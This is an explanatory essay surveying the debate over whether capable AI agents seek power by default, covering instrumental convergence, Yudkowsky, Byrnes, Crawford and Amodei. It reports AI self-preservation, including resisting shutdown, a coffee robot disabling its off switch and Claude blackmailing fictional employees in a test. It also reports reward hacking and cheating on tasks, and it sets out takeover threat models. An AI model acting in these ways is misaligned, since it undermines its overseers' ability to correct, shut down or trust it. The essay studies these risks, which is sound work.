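# Do capable AI agents seek power by default? The strong and weak views, and what balanced incentives would change

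## Instrumental goals, power and what the two sides dispute

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its developers and users did not intend. The concern is mainly about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose most of those steps themselves. It is greatest for future agents that plan and act better than people do. Power here means an agent's general ability to bring about outcomes it might want, and money, computing capacity and influence over people all add to it. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable agent to seek power over people unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, which nobody yet has. Others expect this only of agents with unusual goals or under extreme optimisation, a phrase that has two meanings.

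Both camps start from the observation that agents with very different final goals can share instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, a cellist who lives for music and a father who lives for his children both file their tax returns. Neither cares about the form itself, but trouble with the tax office would interfere with what each does care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used tax returns to make this point in *The Superintelligent Will*. In this literature, an agent has a goal if it selects its actions by how well they lead to some result, whether or not it feels anything.

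### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro gave an early and influential statement of it for machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected such systems to improve themselves, protect their utility functions (the rules that score how good outcomes are for the agent) from modification, guard against harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions. He concluded that giving a system a harmless goal is not enough to make it harmless, and that safety would take careful design. His definition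 leaves open the possibility that such design could counteract the drives.

Omohundro argued in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals about resources, because most goals need physical and computational resources and more resources usually allow better outcomes. His usual example is a chess robot, which has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess once somebody turns it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to that step and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood it, although people at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee, which gives it an incentive to disable its off switch.

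Bostrom's version is more careful and has become the standard one. It holds that there are several things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarises Bostrom as counselling humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. Orthogonality alone would make the behaviour of advanced AI very hard to foresee, but convergence makes it somewhat more predictable.

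Bostrom named five instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still existing then. The second is preventing changes to its final goals, because an agent can do more for a goal it still has. Bostrom thought this was in a sense more basic than survival, since software can copy itself and need not preserve any particular copy. The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

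Each has exceptions, which later retellings often omit. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. It might prefer less intelligence if intelligence uses too many resources. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has fixed itself to a rock and no longer has to swim. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have equally powerful rivals or lack the technology to expand efficiently.

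Bostrom limited his most alarming claims to what he called a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition. He argued that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead such an agent to acquire resources without limit, because self-replicating space probes would make each further gain so easy. If its only final goal were to calculate the decimals of pi, it would still have reason in many situations to eliminate potential threats to itself. He added in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

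### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the steps from "power would help" to "the agent will disempower humanity" into three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument that AI threatens human survival by seeking power needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But Thorstad quotes three recent definitions of instrumental convergence, from Adam Bales and colleagues, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Bales,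 and all three include only the claim that certain goals are useful.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is therefore true of him and money, but the corresponding prediction about his conduct is false. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument because pursuit comes in degrees. Like most people, Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month, but few people rob banks, and very few want permanent control over humanity. He thinks so few want that control partly because they would be unlikely to get it and partly because most people find world domination rather unappealing.

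Let *B* be the value of some gain in power to an agent, given all its goals, and let *C* be everything the agent counts against getting it, including any weight it gives to the people it would harm. Goal Realization is the claim that *B* is greater than zero. But an agent acts only if *B* is greater than *C*, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires this to hold even when *C* includes the disempowerment of everyone. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives some kinds of human disempowerment much less disvalue than it should, so *C* is too small. In "rapid swamping", it values another goal so strongly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the harm, so *B* is too large.

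The bank example shows that we cannot infer that an agent will seek power just because power would be useful to it. It does not show how large *C* will be in a capable AI. Someone who believes that AI agents seek power by default can accept the description of Thorstad's character and reply that his scruples came from evolution and upbringing. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence would not supply them. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine places no final value on anything except digits, so by stipulation its *C* contains only practical drawbacks such as effort and the risk of failure. For such an agent, the three rungs are nearly the same, at least where it could win with little effort or risk. It remains open whether the agents people build will resemble the pi machine or Thorstad.

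### Strong and weak priors

A prior about power-seeking is an estimate, made before examining a particular capable agent, of how likely it is that the agent would seek power over people if it could succeed. A strong prior puts that probability high, while a weak prior puts it low and holds that only specific facts about the agent's goals, training or situation should raise it. Both include the condition "if it could succeed" to separate what an agent is disposed to do from what its circumstances allow. An agent that leaves power alone only because it would fail to get it still counts as one that would seek power.

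People with strong and weak priors both accept Goal Realization. Those with a strong prior also accept Goal Pursuit, and they accept Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for capable agents built without a solution that has yet to be found, though they may believe one exists. Those with a weak prior can accept a moderate form of Goal Pursuit, in which artificial agents sometimes gather resources or keep their options open much as people do, but they don't expect Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from capable agents in general.

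A researcher's initial estimate of how likely an agent is to seek power affects what they conclude from later evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher starts at 90 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and both watch the agent behave well through a long series of tests. If good behaviour is five times as likely from an agent that would not seek power as from one that would, Bayes' rule lowers the first estimate to about 64 per cent and the second to about 1 per cent. The factor of five is open to dispute. Thorstad concedes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing the plan. If a power-seeking agent would also pass the tests, the factor falls towards one and neither researcher should change their estimate much.

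The strong and weak views are the ends of a range, and many researchers stand somewhere between them. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known example. He regards creating agents much more intelligent than people as playing with fire, but argues that such agents would plausibly have an incentive to seek power if their objectives are problematic. In the step about behaviour in the six-step argument he builds on this, he claims only that some misaligned systems (systems with goals their designers did not want) will seek power over people in high-impact ways. The argument does not require that most of them will.

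### Two meanings of optimisation pressure

Much of the public argument depends on the phrase "extreme optimisation pressure", which people use in two senses. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for high-scoring results. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, could see an innocuous goal turning into dangerous power-seeking only if somebody applied extreme optimisation pressure to the AI, and he advised developers not to do so. A commenter replied that Crawford had the direction wrong, because in the scenario that worries people, the AI applies the pressure to the world.

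Pressure on an AI comes mostly from training, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the system to raise its score. If the score is a poor stand-in for what the developers want, a procedure that searches harder is more likely to find a way to raise the score without doing what they want. In one case that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Pressure by an AI is the agent's own search through possible plans. Either kind of pressure can exist without the other. A chess program written entirely by hand has had no training but may still examine millions of positions before each move, while an image classifier can be trained for a very long time and not search through plans at all.

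One of Crawford's examples, taken from Bostrom, shows how easily the meanings are confused. Bostrom imagined an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks its count repeatedly because some small chance of a mistake always remains. If the chance of an error starts at 1 per cent and each check halves it, the tenth check adds about one part in 100,000 to the probability of success. An agent that maximises expected utility will still make that check if checking has no downside. Bostrom included this condition, saying that the agent would go on, acquiring more resources for the purpose, as long as there was no relevant cost and no better alternative. If each check instead reduced utility by one millionth of the value of success, the agent would stop after the thirteenth. The pressure to keep checking comes from the agent's decision rule, applied to a goal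 it can never be quite certain of having met, and not from hard training.

The two readings differ on when danger begins. If the danger comes from pressure on the AI, it begins when developers train for higher scores than they need. Developers can reduce that pressure, and Crawford thought they had no economic reason to want a machine that spends a fortune on one more decimal place of certainty. If the danger comes from pressure by the AI, an ordinary training run could be enough to create it. It begins when an agent has desires about the future that its makers did not intend, and can also find and carry out plans that nobody anticipated. The reader who answered Crawford argued that companies will pay for this planning ability, since an AI without it could not found a business or run a research programme. On this view, easing off in training does not address the problem, because developers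 cannot reliably choose an AI's motives with precision.

An AI can also exert pressure indirectly, through another AI it builds. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an AI that dislikes effort and stops as soon as a job is done. Building a harder-working mind might be about as easy for such an AI as doing the job itself, and the new mind need not be lazy. They accept that training could produce a language model that talks and acts like a lazy, easily satisfied person, but predict that the trait would not last in an AI useful enough to develop miracle cures. The worry depends on how easy the helper is to build and whether the lazy agent cares what the helper does afterward.

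## The case that capable agents seek power by default

Researchers with a strong prior say that capable agents will seek power "by default", meaning that this will happen if developers go on building AI much as they do now and nobody finds a way to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds this prior. In September 2021 he debated the question online with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who was less certain, in the first of a series of conversations that MIRI published. When Ngo wrote in a summary that methods for controlling advanced AI "will" fall far short, Yudkowsky objected to the word. The failure he expected was "a result of people doing what they seem to be doing, not an inevitability". He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5.

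The claim that capable agents seek power by default doesn't settle how hard it would be to find a solution. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of future AI that would learn and plan much like a human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues for the strong prior but thinks the technical problem is less intractable than Yudkowsky seems to think.

The phrase "by default" can also shift the burden of proof to those who disagree. Byrnes's later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is a conversation with a fictional optimist, who complains that nobody may simply declare an unprecedented belief to be the default. Byrnes replies with a positive argument. Earlier work had left room for one, since *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, called the case for Omohundro's drives intuitively compelling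 but "primarily philosophical".

### The argument from plans

Yudkowsky's argument is about plans rather than the agent's psychology. He suggested thinking of a machine that maximises paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine, which produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. The device has no desires or fears, but if killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. He told Ngo that the plan's effectiveness is "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers". A search for effective plans can therefore find this one even if the agent has no desire for power.

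*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) mentions a gentler example from Nate Soares, in which an agent has to send a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A thorough plan deals with anything that could put fog in the way. People could fill the room with fog, so the plan would include stopping them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote out the whole argument as he understood it. High-impact plans require forecasting what might happen, noticing obstacles and searching for ways around them, because a plan made without this soon goes wrong. Developers keep selecting AI systems that can do more impressive things, so they will eventually select systems that reason this way. This selection does not determine which goals the plans serve, but survival and power are useful for most goals. Shah concluded that we should expect catastrophe unless people find a way to constrain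 the goals. Yudkowsky asked him to replace the "unless" condition with "by default", because he did not want to rule out other kinds of solution.

Ngo looked for ways to get an AI's plans without the danger, such as having it only write plans and leaving people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in the work, whoever does it. If a superintelligence designed molecular machines, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype its DNA sequences into an email to the laboratory. He granted that a planner that considered only hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but said somebody could make it dangerous just by giving it the real situation as input.

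Ngo's proposal still partly holds after this reply. An AI could work out which plan would achieve a goal without choosing what to say in order to achieve one. Shah added that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. Writing plans down therefore raises the level of intelligence at which the danger starts, even if it does not remove the danger.

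Ngo also asked whether training could make an AI spend 99 per cent of its time on the engineering problem and 1 per cent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators. He also doubted that training would keep the two abilities separate, since training a system to drive red cars superbly also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. Hard problems contain many smaller problems, and he expected training to produce one general way of solving them before it produced a separate trick for each. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants.

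But Yudkowsky conceded that an AI could plausibly prove mathematical theorems far better than any person without pursuing goals in the world. He set this possibility aside because he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world. The strong prior he defends is therefore about AI that can do difficult, open-ended work in the physical and social world.

The argument's first claim, that taking control would yield more of the goal, is plausible when the goal is open-ended and the agent is able to carry out a plan to take control. Researchers have since tried to prove how many goals it holds for. The claim that an effective search will find this plan is almost true by definition, since a search that misses a plan we can see is not very effective. That claim is less certain for real systems, which may search very well in one area and poorly in another.

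The argument's weakest step is from finding the plan to choosing it, as in Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob. Shah objected to this step, though he agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist reasoning, which chooses actions by their expected results, is a major source of danger and that developers will build AI that uses it. He thought such reasoning was dangerous only when "aimed" at a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that the goal would turn out good enough without much special effort.

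### Byrnes's two explanations

Byrnes reaches the strong prior by asking how an AI could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, without human help. An AI that acted at random would practically never succeed, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One explanation is consequentialism, in which an agent has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Planning algorithms work this way, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward, tends to produce consequentialist agents. The other explanation is imitative learning, in which developers train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations and then have it do what it predicts.

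Byrnes thinks consequentialist algorithms are ruthless because they look for whatever maximises an objective, by any available means. This turns harmless objectives into alarming ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for the surest way to make the person happy, which could mean drugging them by force. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", since a trainer can penalise only the lies they notice. Byrnes cites the experience of researchers who worked with such algorithms before language models became dominant. One of his examples in *Foom & Doom 2* is a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

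The Tetris program scored well without doing what its makers wanted, as did the agent that put a bucket over its head instead of watering tomatoes. This was not power-seeking, because pausing the game was enough to get the best result. Byrnes himself would be happy for ruthless AI to play chess or design computer chips. Ruthlessness leads to power over people only if the agent also has a goal in the wider world that such power would serve.

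Byrnes argues that people are consequentialists too, but that most aren't ruthless because evolution built social instincts into human motivation. He imagines an agent without those instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The agent learns that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, but it joins the queue only if it already wants ice cream, and it doesn't pity the man if he looks sad. Watching kind people would likewise teach it how kindness works without making it kind. Developers could in principle write a reward function, the rule that scores behaviour in training, that made kindness rewarding in itself. Nobody yet knows how to write one, though Byrnes is working on the problem.

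### Language models and the two routes to superintelligence

Byrnes concedes that today's large language models are not ruthless by default. Developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people, and the models then produce similar text. The models are mostly not ruthless because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of the models' competent behaviour to imitation. He supports this with partly made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and a model trained on text with a probability of 0.1 per cent. Training on ratings of its answers might raise this to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent.

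By these numbers, imitation contributes more only if we count in powers of ten. Learning from text then supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten between the untrained and the finished model, or about 95 per cent. But the later training multiplies the chance of success by 300, turning a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. One reader of the February essay raised a related objection that developers now use reinforcement learning for a growing share of training, so older findings about where models get their abilities may not hold for long.

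Byrnes expects that trend to make models less safe. Training on human ratings removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it cannot distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that will end when an opportunity comes, because the two look the same to raters. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes cites informal reports from heavy users that recent models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, but he presumes that developers will fix the training tasks that let models succeed by cheating.

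Byrnes is not optimistic about superintelligence, because he thinks imitation cannot reach it. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes two routes to it. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never get far beyond what people have already worked out, so developers eventually reach superintelligence with another kind of AI that draws on consequentialism. In the second, somebody finds out how to take language models far beyond human data, which Byrnes thinks is possible only by making them draw on consequentialism as well. He expects a new kind of AI but says the route hardly matters, because either one leads to ruthless AI unless somebody has learned how to prevent it.

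This reasoning assumes that the list of two explanations is complete. When one reader asked how anybody could know this, another answered that people have thought about the problem for decades and no other method works yet. That is a fair reason to take the list seriously, but it reflects only what people know now.

Another commenter questioned the limit on imitation, arguing that a perfect imitator of people would invent new things because people do. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, or at least not well enough to invent a new field.

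The argument is weakest where it moves from a language model that uses consequentialism to one that is ruthless. A single system can combine imitation and consequentialism. People show that a consequentialist can have social motives, and a model that began by imitating people might keep something like those motives as it learned to pursue outcomes. One commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could preserve a decent character by continuing to train for it, but was less confident about superintelligence.

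Byrnes answers that an AI learning indefinitely without human input needs some objective measure of success, and that enough of this learning will dilute what the model picked up from human text. He supports this with a thought experiment about AIs that spend centuries in a sealed box. He may be right, but his claim is a forecast about how training changes a model, and it needs support beyond the two explanations.

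### The argument from competition

Even if a careful developer builds a capable agent that holds back from taking power, another developer can still build a stronger one that does not. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, even in the best case, only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, for between three months and two years. After that, he said, too many groups would have code that could destroy the world if somebody ran it at a large enough scale.

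In the conversation with Shah, he imagined a company whose AI starts trying to manipulate people. The managers recognise the warning sign but know they can only hide it, because they can't fix its cause. If they stop, they can only wait for somebody else to destroy the world instead. Byrnes adds a commercial reason to expect this. He doubts that developers will settle for models that only imitate, because he sees a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can create new sciences and industries as people have done.

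Yudkowsky therefore thinks that the first group with AGI has to use it to stop everyone else. His example of a drastic enough act was releasing tiny self-replicating machines to melt the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he said this stood in for something else that would be easier to do safely. He thinks any AI able to do something so drastic is itself dangerous, so a cautious developer cannot avoid the danger by building a weak one. Ngo proposed milder measures, such as monitoring AI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing a secret race. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not accept monitoring strict enough to work. Shah was more hopeful and expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

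Competition supports a conclusion about the whole population of agents, which is different from the strong prior about each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of producing an agent that seeks power over people. The chance that at least one does is then about 64 per cent, so someone with a weak prior about any particular agent can still worry a great deal about all of them together. The figure falls towards 5 per cent if the projects copy one another's methods and so tend to succeed or fail together.

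The argument also assumes that restraint makes an AI less powerful, and that neither governments nor well-behaved AI systems would stop the least careful developer. The second assumption is weaker because it is a forecast about politics, which we cannot settle by studying the nature of agents.

### The missing control over motives

All three arguments also depend on the premise that developers cannot yet set an AI's motives precisely. If they could, they would give a powerful planner a goal under which taking control ranked low, and they would give a consequentialist agent something like social instincts. A rival's stronger AI would also do what its makers intended, and the remaining danger would come from people who wanted power for themselves. Soares accepts this in *But why would the AI kill us?*, writing that an AI would not kill people if it cared about them and enjoyed having them around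 more than the alternatives. But he thinks that nobody knows how to build such an AI and that researchers do not seem on course to find out.

To explain why training doesn't give this control, Yudkowsky compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced people with no explicit desire to spread them. It kept whatever motives worked at the time, such as tastes that led to a healthy diet before foods like ice cream existed. Similarly, training an AI to score well may leave it with motives that lead to high scores only under training conditions.

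Developers also cannot train directly on the actions that matter most. They can label examples reliably only while the AI is too weak to fool or harm them, and must then hope that its good behaviour carries over to far more powerful actions. Yudkowsky expects the AI's problem-solving ability to carry over, but not its willingness to accept correction.

Shah agreed that this could go wrong but saw no reason to be nearly certain that it would. Returning to the example of the cars, he said nobody would argue that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, so unfamiliar conditions alone do not show that good behaviour will fail. Yudkowsky thinks accepting correction is different from driving because it runs against the structure of effective problem-solving. MIRI had tried and failed to define a goal under which an AI would let people shut it down without trying to make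 them do so. The failure is some evidence for his view, but it concerned exact mathematical goals, and a trained AI may not have one.

Imprecise control does not by itself make dangerous motives likely. People with a strong prior reach a high probability by inferring from instrumental convergence that power would be useful for most of the motives an AI could end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that current methods could give a superintelligence an enormous variety of final goals. Such an AI would be a threat even if it were indifferent to people rather than hostile.

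This is the weakest inference in the case. A wide range of possible motives is little evidence of which are likely, because training does not pick motives at random. Parents cannot set their children's motives precisely either, and few children grow up wanting to rule the world. Byrnes argues that children start with social instincts, which an AI trained by reinforcement alone would lack. That argument applies much less to an AI that begins by imitating people, since its training does give it a human starting point. For such an AI, the dispute is over how much of that starting point would survive the later training that makes it more capable.

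## The case that power-seeking needs unusual conditions

People with a weak prior can accept that power is useful and that developers cannot set an AI's motives precisely, but they doubt that these two facts make a grab for power likely. Crawford shares this doubt, though not on the grounds that AI is "just math" or has no will of its own, since bridges have no will either and sometimes collapse. He expects intelligent systems to game the rules and deceive others for advantage, as people do. But most people who betray an employer or a client take bribes or pad their bills, and Crawford asked why an AI's misbehaviour should extend to taking over the world.

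Crawford rated the danger on a four-level scale. At the first level, nobody can use a technology safely, and some people put advanced AI there until somebody finds a way to control its goals. He put AI at the second or third level, where a trained professional, and perhaps a prudent layman, can use it safely. He added that reckless or malicious use might still carry unacceptable risks.

### Ordinary tasks and the extra nine

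Crawford's main argument is that an ordinary task does not justify spending vast resources on a slightly higher chance of success. He was responding to an example from Arbital, a wiki about making AI systems pursue what people intend. In the example, an AI's only goal is to keep one button pressed, and any plan that is very likely to succeed can be made slightly more likely to succeed by using up one more star. Crawford replied that a button-pressing robot does not need to go from a 99.999 per cent chance of success to 99.9999 per cent. Using up a star for that gain would be a terrible investment, and he expected businesses to want AI that understands return on investment. Even a real paperclip factory is run for profit, so it would not flood its own market.

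Raising the chance of success from 99.999% to 99.9999% adds only nine in a million, which is worth less than a penny if the task is worth £1,000. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, an agent that weighs such gains against the resources it uses will soon stop trying to improve its odds, while an agent whose only goal is the button will keep trying.

The reader who answered Crawford thought he was relying on how absurd the scenario sounds. The reader had already eaten 40,000 meals and still wanted another, and asked whether that was absurd too. An AI might want the extra nine even though people see no point in it, because nobody can yet choose its motives precisely enough to rule this out. The comparison shows that a desire need not make sense to outsiders. But hunger is a poor example of a limitless desire, because a meal satisfies it for several hours and few people seize resources to guarantee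 the next one.

One of Crawford's own examples exposes a gap in his appeal to incentives. The designers of an agent in a boat-racing game wanted it to finish quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Incentives affect what developers try to build, but here they got a boat that never finishes, which nobody had an economic reason to build. Still, the boat doesn't show that training tends to produce agents that pursue a goal regardless of the effort or resources required, because going in circles was an easy way to score. The reader's reply therefore shows that an AI could want the extra nine, but not that it probably would.

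Crawford also considered asking an AI not to optimise so hard. He dismissed the objection that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one as speculation based on more speculation. The reader thought this would be an ordinary step, because the AI could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness. But the AI in the reader's example has only two goals, to have exactly 32 paperclips and to avoid effort. An AI that also cared whether its owner had approved the server would have a reason not to rent one without approval.

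### The evidence up to 2023

Crawford looked for all the theoretical and experimental work offered as support for power-seeking, including the work Carlsmith had cited. He thought the main theoretical source, a theorem, added little to the intuition that it is better to have options. Most of the experimental evidence came from three studies.

In a 2022 study, researchers at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would pursue great wealth or object to a change in their core goal. They reported that instrumental subgoals were an emerging problem in current models. Crawford objected that a model trained mostly on human text may well express a liking for money or survival, but that this is not evidence that it would secretly plan to get them when given another goal.

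Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This is weak evidence for either side, because a model that fails to acquire resources may lack the skill, and the dispute is about what a model would do if it could succeed.

In an OpenAI experiment from 2020, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek over tens of millions of games. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away, and eventually everything else the seekers could use. Carlsmith interpreted this as agents discovering that resources are useful. Crawford pointed out that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them, and argued that the behaviour therefore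 came from competition over directly useful tools. He conceded that a more intelligent agent might have thought further ahead.

He concluded that there was "neither a strong theoretical nor empirical basis for power-seeking". One reader objected that people expected unsupported objects to fall long before anyone had a mathematical theory of gravity, and that we can likewise see people with goals seeking money and allies. This is a fair defence of the moderate form of Goal Pursuit, but it does not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

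The empirical part of Crawford's conclusion is also out of date. Anthropic has since run a laboratory test in which its model Claude learned that it was about to be shut down, and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same. Defenders of the weak prior can no longer cite an absence of worrying behaviour, and have to explain why such behaviour doesn't amount to a general drive for power.

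### Amodei's charge against the pessimists

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thinks millions of copies of it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, so he asks whether they would. He rejects the view that AI will simply do what its developers trained it to do, citing behaviour such as deception, blackmail and cheating on tasks.

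He also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power. He reconstructs the argument for it as follows. Developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model generalises from this, either coming to want power for its own sake or reasoning about each new task in a way that leads to seeking power. It then treats the real world as one more task.

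Amodei complains that people mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his experience, tidy stories about AI often turn out to be wrong, especially stories about how a model will generalise from millions of training environments. He objects most to the hidden assumption that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must pursue it by clean consequentialist reasoning.

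He counters this with Anthropic's research on models' psychological complexity. While learning to predict human text, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". Researchers believe that later training mostly selects among these personas rather than installing a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model need not work out every method from the desired result. If so, the search for effective plans, on which Yudkowsky's argument depends, is always constrained.

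One of the experiments he describes fits this picture well. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the developers understand their training tasks. A model that pursued only a high score would have had no obvious reason to turn destructive elsewhere, or to stop when the instructions changed. The result favours the persona explanation over the single-goal one, but it also shows that a small change in instructions can move a model from one persona to another.

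That is why Amodei accepts what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" version of the worry. Models develop many strange behaviours that nobody intended, and some of these will be coherent, persistent and destructive. As models become more capable, the harm could grow from individuals to humanity. An AI might rebel because it has read many stories in which AIs rebel, or decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals. It might believe it is in a video game and must defeat every other player. It could also have a power-hungry personality and enjoy the idea of having power more than anything it could achieve with it.

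He says that most of these cases are not exactly power-seeking. The distinction is smaller than it sounds, because an AI that had decided to exterminate humanity would need a great deal of power to do it, and instrumental convergence would apply from then on. He differs from the pessimists on how often an AI would develop a destructive aim in the first place. He denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he thinks there is a real chance of it. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would reliably keep the others in check, since the whole industry uses similar training methods, which might fail everywhere at once.

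### The replies to Amodei

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the remark about a single goal a clear strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that he and others talked about a superintelligence with only one goal because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky would expect the same result from an AI that valued paperclips at two points each, staples at three, giant mechanical clocks at a thousand, and a hundred other things besides.

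This answers part of the charge. More resources mean more clocks as well as more paperclips, so wanting more kinds of things does not make power less useful. But if the agent also wants people to keep control of their own future, seizing power conflicts with something it wants, as robbing a bank does for Thorstad. Amodei's point is that humanlike motivations may include goals like this, while Yudkowsky's list contains only manufactured objects.

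One forum commenter, who is also very worried about AI, disagreed that Amodei had attacked a strawman. The commenter argued that a superintelligent consequentialist with a hundred simple goals would still behave as if it had one, and that Amodei's mistake was to call this a hidden assumption when it is a conclusion people have argued for at length. This criticism seems fairer than the strawman accusation, because the pessimists do expect coherent, relentless pursuit of goals, and they give reasons for it that Amodei's essay barely discusses.

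Mowshowitz also denies that the danger depends on consequentialism. He claims that an AI guided by virtues would conclude that it is good to grow more powerful, and so would one guided by rules, unless its designers had made it rather dumb. He gives little argument for this. Many people count restraint among the virtues, and a rule against taking control of others would forbid the kind of power-seeking that makes AI dangerous.

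His more serious objection is that psychological complexity will not last. He regards it as a way of coping with limitations, and expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. Amodei himself says that models become more coherent over long tasks as they become more capable. But the comparison with human experts supports only the claim that greater skill removes clumsy methods, not the further claim that it removes all but the simplest motives. Chess players who improve lose bad habits in their play, but they usually still care about their families.

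Mowshowitz endorses another reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks Amodei relies too much on evidence about current models. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 per cent. He expects that AI systems doing AI research could quickly produce successors far more capable than the systems Amodei compares to Nobel Prize winners. These successors would be more likely to pursue long-term goals very effectively, and people might not understand many of their actions even after a long investigation. He thinks a takeover would be very likely if developers trained them with no better control than they have today, although AI might help developers improve their methods in time.

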